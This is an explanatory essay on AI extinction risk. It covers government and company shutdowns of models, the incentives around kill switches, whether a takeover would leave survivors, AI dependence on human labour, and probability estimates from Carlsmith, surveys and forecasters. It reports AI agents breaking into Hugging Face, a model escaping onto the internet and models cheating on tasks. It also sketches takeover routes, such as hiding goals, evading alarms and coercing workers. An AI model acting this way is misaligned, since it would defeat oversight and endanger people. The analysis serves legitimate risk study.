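The government used its power only in the June case. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology away from foreign buyers, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Both returned on 1 July. According to *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, an article from NEPIC, an industry group in north-east England, officials feared that people could use the models as weapons, and British users lost access without warning.

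A government can therefore act quickly even when no law clearly covers what it wants to do. Lieu's office complained that the department "had to awkwardly use an export law". This would matter more if a model had started acting by itself inside an American company, because export controls are much better suited to a model that foreigners might misuse.

OpenAI ordered its own pauses. In August, more than five weeks after its agents had started breaking into Hugging Face, Axios reported that the company was pausing some of its reinforcement learning and rewriting its safety rules. OpenAI acted much faster in September, when its pause began on the day that a research model got onto the internet.

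Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would wait until January to start its next large training run so that it could improve security and alignment, though smaller-scale research would continue. The delay is unusual because no incident prompted it. The AI Futures Project modelled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

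That is about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Such a small carryover is unsurprising, since other companies are still training their models and Anthropic's researchers can keep looking for better methods. But if Anthropic fixes a serious security weakness during the six weeks, that could be worth far more than the postponement.

None of these cases tested an AI that resisted. In June, the company obeyed the government's order, and the models ran on servers that the company or its suppliers controlled. OpenAI paused work on its own machines, and its trouble in September came from a faulty shutdown mechanism. Anthropic delayed a model that did not exist yet. The stoppages are good evidence that people can halt AI work for days or weeks when the companies cooperate, but almost no evidence about what would happen if an AI had copies elsewhere or was trying to persuade its operators to wait.

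### Who wants to pull the switch?

Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where one would be trivial to build. A company that shuts down a system loses money and may fall behind its competitors. If the shutdown works, nobody can see the disaster it prevented, so the company may look as though it panicked.

A company also counts mainly its own losses. Suppose a pause would cost $100 million and has a 1% chance of preventing a disaster that would do $50 billion of damage. On average the pause would save $500 million, so it is worth doing. But if the company would pay for only a tenth of the damage, the pause would save it $50 million on average, and the company would do better financially to carry on.

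Extinction changes this calculation, because the company's owners would die too. But competition would still weaken their reason to stop. If five companies were running equally dangerous projects, one that stopped would bear the full loss from stopping but remove at most about a fifth of the danger. Each might be willing to stop only if the others did too.

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic show that companies sometimes stop anyway. Amodei called publicly for a slower pace in September, and Altman and Musk soon supported him. Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, suggested mandatory kill switches. This evidence counts against the strongest version of Vermeer's point, but all three voluntary stoppages affected research and training. Only the government-ordered stoppage took products away from existing customers.

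Withdrawing a product will become harder as more people depend on it. A company that uses an AI to help write reports can manage without it for 19 days, but a company whose AI runs its warehouses and pays its suppliers may not survive that long. Governments will have the same problem once AI systems help to run hospitals or power grids. The AI Kill Switch Act would partly address this by requiring Homeland Security to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and whether companies should be able to slow a system down or move its work to a backup or an earlier version. These alternatives would make a shutdown less disruptive, but an earlier version might have the same fault.

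Countries that rely on foreign AI can also suffer from a shutdown they had no say in. ITPro's article argues that a British kill switch would solve only half the national-security problem, because British firms would still depend on technology from abroad. Smith points out that Britain has no general-purpose model developer of its own. A British minister who ordered a shutdown would therefore cut off something the country could not replace, and might hesitate longer than an American one.

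Officials are tempted to wait because the harm from a shutdown is certain and immediate, while the danger from the AI is usually uncertain. A false alarm also makes the next order harder to give, because an official who has shut down hospital systems for nothing will probably want much better evidence the second time.

### A power that governments could abuse

Some people worry more about an unjustified shutdown order than a late one. In the headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, an article for the conservative site Townhall, Charles (2026) warns that the American bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". Smith has a similar concern about Britain. She accepts that AI carries real risks, but complains that ministers were seeking very broad discretion at a stage when Parliament would probably have only one day to examine it.

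To guard against arbitrary orders, the bill requires the Secretary to find that an incident has occurred, keep the response proportionate and report to Congress, and the company can go to court. But the bill defines an incident very broadly. A system that pursues any goal its developer did not intend might qualify, and today's models often cheat on tasks. A Secretary who wanted to punish a company could therefore probably find an incident at any large developer. The main protection would then be the requirement that the response be proportionate, and a company could wait months for a court to decide whether the government had met it.

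A narrower definition would help. For instance, the bill could require serious harm, a credible threat of it, or an attempt to evade control. This would exclude ordinary cheating but still allow an order before anyone died.

Refusing to pass a kill-switch law would not remove the government's power to stop a model. The Commerce Department stopped two models in June without such a law, and OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this is a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing models. Governments are likely to improvise in an emergency, so without a clear law, they may use a poorly defined power with no reports to Congress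 and no set route of appeal.

### Rules and rehearsals

Clear rules also save time. Without them, officials who learn of a dangerous system have to work out who is in charge, which law applies and what the company can do. Colgan and colleagues found that even cutting the power to a known data centre would probably require a court order. If a law already settled those questions, officials would only have to decide whether the danger was real.

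Companies can settle many of these questions without a law. Kahana says that shutdown controls depend on companies deciding in advance how they will respond, and that those without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system". The policy has to name the person who decides, name a deputy for when that person is asleep, and specify how much evidence justifies a shutdown.

Rehearsals would show whether the plan works. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed when the company needed it in September, and a full practice run might have revealed the problem earlier. Practising with a hospital or a bank would show which services break when a model is shut down, so that their managers could arrange backups. A false alarm would then do less damage, so officials would need less proof before acting.

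Exercises like the ones in the British amendment would help most when people know something is wrong but lose hours deciding what to do. They would help much less against an AI that behaved well until it had copies in several countries, because nobody would have a reason to start the procedure before then. An AI that could read its operators' emergency plan might also learn what sets off an alarm and avoid it.

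## Could any of this kill every human being?

Even if an AI turned against people, killed enormous numbers of them and outlasted every attempt to switch it off, humanity would go extinct only if nobody survived. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an explainer from the volunteer project AISafety.info, quotes a participant in a forecasting tournament who thought that perhaps the most common argument there against extinction from AI was that killing nearly everyone is "incredibly difficult".

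If 99.99% of eight billion people died, 800,000 would remain, about the population of a fairly large city. Even a disaster that killed 99.9999% would leave 8,000.

A disaster also has to reach people before it can kill them. If one killed 99.99% of the people it reached but missed 1% of humanity, about 81 million people would survive, nearly all because it never reached them. The last people alive would be the hardest to kill. Some people live on remote islands, in the Arctic or in deserts, and a few groups in the Amazon and the Andaman Islands avoid outsiders altogether. Others would hide once they understood the danger.

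### How few people could recover?

Biologists have no single figure for the smallest population that can recover, because it depends on how long the population has to last. A well-known rule of thumb is an "effective" population of at least 50 in the short term and 500 in the long term. Effective size is a genetic measure, and across 102 species it averaged about a tenth of the actual number of animals. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes*, which reviews these estimates, gives 2,500 to 5,000 individuals as the equivalent of the long-term figure. It also cites an average of about 7,300 adults from a study of 102 vertebrate populations.

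Populations below these figures often survive, at least for decades. *Inevitable fates?* (2026) followed threatened species under human management and found that many had recovered from tiny numbers. It also cites assessments that two species, one down to 45 animals and the other to ten, had not suffered much from inbreeding. Human survivors would have no outside managers, but unlike these animals, they could plan.

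Inbreeding would probably not be the survivors' main problem. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, a study of why the Neanderthals died out, simulated groups that started with between 50 and 5,000 members. When inbreeding was about as harmful as it is in modern humans, it put only the groups of 50 at risk. But small groups also have trouble finding partners and can be unlucky with births and deaths, and all these problems together might have been enough to wipe out the Neanderthals.

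Evidence from human history points to a similar range. *Life on the edge* (Blinkhorn, Timbrell and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that hunter-gatherers need a connected population of several hundred, and perhaps more than 1,000, to survive long term. The paper calculates that Malta could have fed at most about 170 hunter-gatherers 8,500 years ago, yet people lived there for at least a thousand years. It concludes that new people must have kept arriving, crossing more than 80 kilometres of sea. Small, isolated groups can also lose skills. After rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia, its people seem to have stopped fishing and making bone tools, but they survived for thousands of years.

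A larger founding group can grow into a population of millions. *Genome-wide data from medieval German Jews* estimates that the ancestors of today's Ashkenazi Jews had an effective population of about 1,600 for roughly 20 generations, starting about a thousand years ago. Because they lived among much larger societies, their example shows that a small group can recover genetically but not that it can feed itself alone.

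A few thousand people who could reach one another and grow food would probably have a good chance. Scattered survivors would have a worse chance. If the 800,000 were spread evenly, a city of a million would have 100 survivors and a town of 10,000 would have one. But they would have tools, books, seeds and stored food that no prehistoric hunter-gatherer had, and only a few groups would need to succeed.

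### RAND's test of three threats

In 2025 Vermeer and two RAND colleagues, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They started from the hypothesis that AI could not be shown to threaten extinction, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They tried to disprove this by examining three threats: nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate climate change. Vermeer explained the results in a Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

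Even if an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. There are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would put less material into the air than the asteroid impact that probably killed off the dinosaurs.

The researchers did consider pathogens a plausible extinction threat. They thought a pathogen could in principle kill nearly 100% of the people it infected, so the main constraint was reaching everybody. Some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they saw what was happening, and the AI would have to find another way to kill them.

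Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move to places that were still habitable, even if only near the poles. But some greenhouse gases are far stronger than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could leave nowhere habitable. That is less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year, but producing it would still take a huge chemical industry. The AI would also have to hide what it was doing from the people who monitor the atmosphere.

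RAND concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had all four of these:

- The aim of causing extinction.
- Control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
- The ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
- The ability to keep going without people, because it would have to continue after society collapsed.

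Vermeer thinks that these conditions would be immensely hard to meet and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. He also thinks developers could plausibly build an AI that meets all four conditions, even without meaning to.

The study is good evidence that even a terrible disaster is unlikely to kill everyone by itself, but not that extinction is impossible. The researchers set out to defend that second claim and could not do so for two of the three threats. They also considered only dangers that people already understand. A superintelligence might combine several of these or find others, and nobody can estimate how much that adds to the risk.

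### A disaster ends, but an adversary may not

People who expect extinction think past disasters are a poor guide to the danger from AI. A nuclear explosion has a limited range, and a pandemic slows down as people become immune or avoid one another. *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* argues that an AI in control of the world would be more like a rival civilisation that keeps growing and overcoming obstacles.

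An AI that kept killing survivors could cause extinction even if the initial disaster left many people alive. If 800,000 people survived and the AI killed 5% of those left each month, fewer than 2,000 would be alive after ten years and probably nobody after 25. Births could not make up for losses at that rate. The rate would probably fall, though, as the AI ran out of people who were easy to find.

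The AI would also need a reason to keep looking for survivors. The AISafety.info explainer acknowledges that a few thousand people in the mountains would be no threat to it unless they began to rebuild. Searching every valley and island would require machines that can travel, work and repair one another for years, so this reply depends on the last of RAND's four conditions.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records, spent eight weeks on the subject and hardly changed their minds. One of their main disagreements was whether killing everyone would still be difficult for an advanced AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group had in mind the many large animals that died out after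 humans arrived.

### Extinction as a side effect

Few of those animals died out because anyone wanted them extinct. Yudkowsky and Soares think the most likely outcome is that people would die in much the same way, as a superintelligence used up what humans need to live (*So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on their book's website). They would therefore reject RAND's condition that an AI must aim at extinction.

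The waste heat from rapid growth could be enough by itself to kill everyone. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. After 11 doublings, the waste heat would equal about a third of what the Earth absorbs from the Sun, which would raise the average temperature by more than 20°C. (This assumes that the energy comes from something like nuclear fusion. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway.) People couldn't escape the heat by isolating themselves, as they could in a pandemic. The 11 doublings would take 11 years if energy use doubled every year, but almost four centuries if it doubled every 35 years, which is roughly the recent pace.

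Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe a version that doesn't need a takeover. In their story, robots become better than people at nearly all work and gain legal rights, and soon they make and buy most of the economy's output. Farmland then earns more from solar panels than from crops. People protest, but they have lost their economic and political power, and most of them starve, though nobody set out to kill them.

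In the story, robots make up perhaps 2% of the human-shaped figures on big-city streets soon after 2027. In a city of ten million, that would be about 200,000 robots, several times as many humanoids as manufacturers had shipped worldwide by the autumn of 2026. The dates therefore look much too early, but later dates wouldn't change the mechanism. It requires people to let the change continue for years while food runs short, which seems less likely if they still have any power to stop it.

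### Would an AI bother to spare anyone?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agrees that an all-powerful AI with no reason to keep people alive would end up killing them all, probably through industrial growth. But he thinks it might well have a reason to keep them alive. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he guesses that if misaligned AI seizes power, about half of all people will die and the chance of extinction is about 25%.

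Greenblatt argues that a superintelligence could spare people with very little delay and very few resources. Doing so might slow its expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach in space. Even a slight motive might therefore be enough for it to keep people alive. It might have picked up a trace of concern for them in training, or it might expect some other powerful being to reward it for sparing them. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a slight motive at 85%, and the chance that this would be enough at about 80%, which together give roughly 70%. A slight motive might not be enough if, for example, the AI was impatient or several AIs were racing one another.

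A reader who commented on the post accepted the reasoning but put the chance of even a slight motive at no more than 10% to 15%. The reader argued that making an AI care about people as they really are would take very good alignment, and that developers who achieved that would probably have prevented the takeover too. With this figure, Greenblatt's 70% falls to about 10%, and extinction becomes the likely result of a takeover. Neither number is well supported. Current models do show some concern for people, as Thorstad's cancer example suggested, but nobody knows how much would remain in a system capable of taking over.

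Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, objects that people would fight back as factories replaced their farms, so he expects a takeover to end either with relatively few deaths or with extinction. If he is right, an AI's small preference for keeping people alive might not save them, because that preference would have to outweigh the threat they posed.

Greenblatt's 25% is also weak evidence about the risk of extinction in the next ten years, because he counts any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years and attributes most of the risk to industrial growth, which would take time.

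### Who would keep the machines running?

An AI that killed everyone today would soon destroy itself. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, calls such an attack murder-suicide in a blog post. The AI would need people to run the power stations and to make and install replacement parts. The chips that run AI last about five to seven years, so even with a perfect electricity supply, the AI would lose nearly all its computing power within a decade unless it could make more chips.

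Making more chips would be extremely hard. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists several stages of chip production that depend on one or a few companies. The Dutch company ASML is uniquely important for the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan is central to manufacturing the most advanced chips, and a few Korean and American companies supply the fast memory. These companies also depend on mines, chemical plants, shipping and repair crews. Much of the knowledge exists only in the heads of experienced staff, who know, for example, which setting stops a particular machine from failing.

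Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI systems that could keep running and making more of themselves if every human suddenly died. In a January 2026 post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she writes that AI systems would have to reach this point before they killed the last person, or they would stop running. She guesses that today's AI systems together depend on tens of millions of people.

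A clever AI might take the risk and work out how to make chips afterwards, but AI Impacts replies that this would mean gambling its whole future on untested skills. It could test them first, but people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture much more easily than they would notice its hidden goals. Or it could persuade or force people who have those skills to work for it until it had learned them, which would require controlling a large workforce in many countries.

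This argument doesn't apply to an AI that doesn't care whether it survives. Such an AI would have less reason to seek power, but it might still kill everyone by mistake, or because someone used it to do so. It would have to finish before its own machines failed, and RAND's results suggest that the initial disaster would leave survivors.

### How soon could robots do the work?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years, and she writes in her newsletter that it could happen within five. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% to 20% chance it never happens.

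Cotra and Lee disagree about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects that robots mainly lack good enough "brains", which AI progress should provide. She also expects companies to automate chip factories as fast as they can, because demand for chips is so high. Lee thinks the bodies are a problem too. Human hands are full of touch sensors, heal after a cut and can last for decades, whereas a robot that needs repairs every week creates more work. He adds that developers often get a machine 99% of the way to working and then need years to finish it. When he saw small delivery robots at a university, they seemed ready to spread everywhere, but six years later they had not.

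Shipments of humanoid robots grew rapidly in 2026, from a very low level. Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, reports that manufacturers shipped close to 25,000 in the first half of the year, more than five times as many as a year earlier. But about 70% went to places such as laboratories, schools and exhibitions. Those with real jobs each do one task, such as moving boxes or loading metal parts, in a controlled area. The research firm Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to use humanoids in full production in manufacturing or supply chains through 2028.

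Some humanoid robots do their one task well. Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026) reports that humanoids at a Xiaomi car plant succeeded 98% of the time at a nut-fitting station, one percentage point below human workers, and 90% of the time at sorting covers and folding bins. A robot that fails one time in ten needs someone nearby to correct its mistakes, and if humans were extinct, that would have to be another robot.

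Most of the world's robots are specialised machines rather than humanoids. More than five million industrial robots now work in factories, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). Lee expects such machines to keep doing most of the work while people do the last 1% to 5%. That share matters for extinction because the AI would still need people in thousands of places. If a mine in Chile needs one person to free a jammed machine, for example, the AI needs somebody in Chile.

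The market research firm IDC expects manufacturers to ship more than 750,000 humanoids a year by 2030, Sellers reports. At that rate it would take 27 years to build 20 million, the low end of Cotra's guess about how many people AI needs now. If shipments kept doubling every year after 2030, the total would pass 20 million in 2034. Robots can work at night, so an AI might need fewer of them than it needs people. Hubinger's ten years are therefore long enough only if the robots become good at almost everything and the growth continues for most of the decade.

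Robots that built more robots could speed this up. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note, estimates that once AI can control robots as skilfully as people control their bodies, the number of robots might double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. One of its methods starts from the fact that American factories produce about half the value of their buildings and equipment each year. At that rate, factories that made only more factories would double in roughly two years, and better management by AI might shorten that. Forethought expects this growth to start later than rapid progress in AI and to be slower at first, because a company can copy a new model millions of times almost at once but would need years to build millions of robots.

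A superintelligence might not need robots like today's. Cotra thinks it could invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves from common materials. Bacteria can double within hours, but they can't build a chip factory. Lee thinks such a technology could take decades to develop, even with very capable AI. The 2026 evidence about robots isn't relevant to this possibility, so anyone who expects extinction by about 2030 has to rely heavily on a technology that nobody has made.

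### Losing control first

People could lose control of AI long before it could manage without them. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and stay in charge while people still did essential physical work. She and Lee agree that an AI could direct workers through cameras and earpieces well before robots could replace them, at least a decade before in Lee's view. Cotra thinks it might need only thousands of workers, while Lee thinks it would need far more, perhaps tens of millions.

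Lee's forecast of slow progress in robots is therefore compatible with Christiano's prediction of a possible loss of control by 2029, but not with a prediction that everyone will be dead by then. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) similarly argues that an AI moving its industry into space would become less dependent on people in stages, and that the project would take from several decades to a century.

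The AI's need for workers would protect the species better than it would protect most individuals. Forty million workers are only 0.5% of the world's population. They would need farmers, doctors and teachers, so the AI would have a reason to keep many more people alive, but not necessarily everyone. The protection would also disappear once machines could do the work. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a person and a chess program together now play worse than the program alone.

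The delay would give people some leverage, because workers who run power stations and chip factories can refuse to work or shut them down. But Cotra warns that this leverage shrinks as the number of essential workers falls. An AI that needed 20 million people would have to keep most of them cooperative, while one that needed a thousand could threaten them or find a thousand volunteers. She would like researchers to work out how many people AI depends on today and to track the number each year. The number would be hard to hide, unlike an AI's goals, because it depends on who works in mines, factories and power stations.

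## How do the steps combine into a probability?

Extinction requires all five steps, so its probability is the chance of step 1 multiplied by the conditional probability of each later step, meaning its chance if all the earlier steps have happened. The probability for step 4, for example, is the chance that people fail to stop an AI that is already powerful, working against them and doing harm on a very large scale. That is higher than the chance that they fail to stop an ordinary AI system.

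The table shows two imaginary readers who think about the next ten years. Their figures are illustrations, not anybody's real estimates.

| Step | Sceptical reader | Worried reader | How many times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers build powerful enough AI in time | 50% | 70% | 1.4 |
| 2. It acts against people, or people use it against others | 40% | 70% | 1.75 |
| 3. Harm on a very large scale follows | 30% | 60% | 2 |
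| 4. People fail to stop the AI or contain the harm | 50% | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5. Nobody survives | 20% | 70% | 3.5 |
| All five | 0.6% | 16% | 27 |

The two readers never differ by more than a factor of 3.5 on any step, but their final answers differ by a factor of 27. Two people can therefore read the same evidence fairly similarly and still reach very different answers, so a large gap doesn't prove that either is unreasonable. They disagree most on step 5, which concerns survivors. Without that step, they would give 3% and 24% to a huge disaster that people fail to contain, only an eightfold gap.

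The answers are also very sensitive to small changes in the inputs. Adding ten percentage points to each of the sceptic's figures raises the result from 0.6% to 2.2%, and nobody could show that the adjusted figures are wrong.

### When one fact affects several steps

People can easily get this multiplication wrong by judging each step separately. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous, where each of five steps has a 90% chance of happening, or safe, where each has a 10% chance. Judged separately, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the five gives about 3%. But the chance that all five happen is 59% in the dangerous world and almost zero in the safe one, so the correct answer is the average of those, about 30%.

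The 3% is wrong because the steps provide evidence about one another. Once step 1 has happened, the world is probably the dangerous one, so the chance of step 2 is 82% instead of 50%. Real steps probably share some causes too. For instance, if AI systems can hide their aims from their developers, they are more likely to act against people, and people are less likely to order a shutdown in time.

### Carlsmith's estimate

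The best-known attempt to do this with real estimates is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divided the argument into six premises and gave each a rough personal probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% |
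| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making a dangerous version that still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The probabilities of the six premises multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Even if the first premise were certain, the other five would give only about 8%, so faster AI progress alone probably doesn't explain the change.

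His 5% estimate is for disempowerment, so it has no equivalent of step 5. It also leaves out deliberate misuse and runs to 2070, decades beyond the predictions of September 2026. It is therefore not an estimate of extinction within a few years, though people could easily quote it as one.

Carlsmith acknowledged that his estimate was unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also noted that very specific pictures of the future usually turn out to be wrong, which suggests that he should lower his estimate. And he thought he might be too worried because most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

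### Does splitting the argument bias the answer?

Yudkowsky calls one problem with this method the "multiple stage fallacy". People are reluctant to call anything 99% likely, so each extra step tends to lower the result, whether or not the step is in doubt. Someone who never goes above 90% for any step can't get more than about 35% from ten steps or 12% from twenty, even for an event that is certain to happen.

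Carlsmith responded by redoing his estimate with three broader premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. He admitted that this is a weak check, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had deliberately kept the two versions consistent.

The opposite worry is that a single vivid story makes people's estimates too high. In an experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an outspoken philosophy graduate called Linda. Most participants thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Similarly, a story in which a particular company's model escapes, releases a virus and sends out robots can feel more probable than the claim that AI kills everyone, although each added detail makes the story less probable. Listing the steps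 draws attention to things the story skips, such as who keeps the power stations running.

Both biases are real, but we can't tell from them which answer is right. The first objection is strongest when the later steps are nearly certain once the earlier ones have happened. Yudkowsky and Soares think they are, so their answer is only slightly lower than the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence with today's methods. A sceptic could accept everything they say about multiplying probabilities and still reject the probabilities they use.

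### Several routes to the same outcome

A single chain of steps also leaves out other ways to reach the same result. Carlsmith regarded the product of his probabilities as a lower bound on the probability of a catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

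*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* considers misaligned AI, misuse, careless organisations and competition separately because they depend on different things. A formula that multiplied an AI's capability by its independence would give zero risk for a system that only answers questions, but a person could still use that system to do great harm.

The total risk from several routes depends on how much they overlap. Suppose there are three routes with a 2% chance each. If no two can happen together, the total is 6%. If they are independent, it is about 5.9%. If all three would happen in exactly the same circumstances, it is only 2%. A shared cause therefore makes the total for several routes lower than their sum, although it makes a chain of steps more likely than the separate figures suggest.

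Listing routes can also push an estimate up without any new evidence. In one experiment, people estimated a 58% chance that an American's death was from natural causes. Others estimated the chances of cancer, heart attacks and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. Someone who keeps naming new ways for AI to kill people could make the same mistake.

Some existential catastrophes might not involve a sudden disaster, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts those separately. For instance, if there is a 10% chance of a global disaster and one such disaster in ten permanently damages humanity's prospects, the existential risk from disasters is 1%. A 3% chance that people gradually and permanently lose their influence without any disaster would bring the total to 4%. Most of that extra risk would be disempowerment, so it would add much less to the probability of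 extinction.

### What does 10% in a decade mean for the next three years?

Spread evenly, a 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, which makes about 3% over the first three years.

Few people who give a figure like Hubinger's think the yearly risk is constant. He described the risk from existing models as low, and he worries about much more capable ones. On that view, the risk stays small until somebody builds a superintelligence and then rises steeply. It might fall again if people learned to control such systems.

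We can infer very little about the risk by 2029 from a ten-year figure alone. If the risk is 0.1% a year for the first three years and about 1.5% a year for the next seven, the total for the decade is 10%. The risk over the first three years is then only 0.3%, about a tenth of what a constant annual rate would give. But somebody who expected superintelligence in 2028 could put most of the risk in the first three years and give the same 10% for the decade.

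### What AI researchers said in 2023

Surveys show how common such estimates are, though the answers depend heavily on the question. In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 replied, about 15% of those contacted. The researchers asked some respondents to estimate the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", using three different wordings.

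| Cause in the question | Number of answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because some people gave very high figures. No version of the question is about extinction alone, or about the next ten years.

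The results also contain something very like the Linda mistake, because people seem to have found a more specific danger more likely. Extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so the second figure in the table should not be higher than the first, yet its median is twice as high. Each person saw only one wording, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the same thing had happened in the 2022 survey.

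Wording can matter far more than that. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some rare events. AI researchers work with numbers and may be less easily swayed, but the 5% is still not a precise measurement of what they believe.

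The answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard University event answered a slightly changed version of the first question before the event began. Their median answer was in the 40% to 60% range. AI had advanced in the meantime, but people who choose to attend an event on this subject are probably also more worried than most.

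### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to get more careful answers than a survey can, and to find out whether debate would bring participants' views closer together. According to Hadshar, who helped write up the results, it ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and similar threats.

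*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the participants made their forecasts. They first worked alone, then discussed their forecasts, experts with experts and superforecasters with superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they read what other teams had written. They could change their forecasts after each stage, and they typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

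| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Anything causes extinction | 6% | 1% |
| Anything causes a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity | 20% | 9% |

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports the figures for AI, which differ by a factor of eight. The other figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which adds that few people changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others.

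The outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025 and the experts 8.6%. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and the people with the best scores were neither more nor less worried about the long run than the others.

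For step 1, it is reasonable to judge the experts only on the AI questions, and therefore to trust them more. But success at predicting how well AI will do in a mathematics competition is much weaker evidence of skill at predicting whether AI will turn against people, or whether anyone would survive.

### The 2026 forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked the panel about a catastrophe in which AI leads to the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios.

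| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Hubinger's figure for extinction by 2036 is more than twice the median expert's figure for the milder catastrophe by 2050, even though the expert figure is for rapid progress, which largely presupposes step 1. The milder catastrophe should also be at least as likely as extinction, because it would include AI killing everybody within five years. Hubinger's view is serious and draws on inside knowledge, but it isn't typical of experts.

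The panel answered a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and may now be more worried. It also expects AI to develop much more slowly than the leading companies expect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey in April and May 2026, the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. If AI develops faster than they expect, the rapid scenario deserves more weight, but that doesn't necessarily change the figures for that scenario, which already assume rapid progress.

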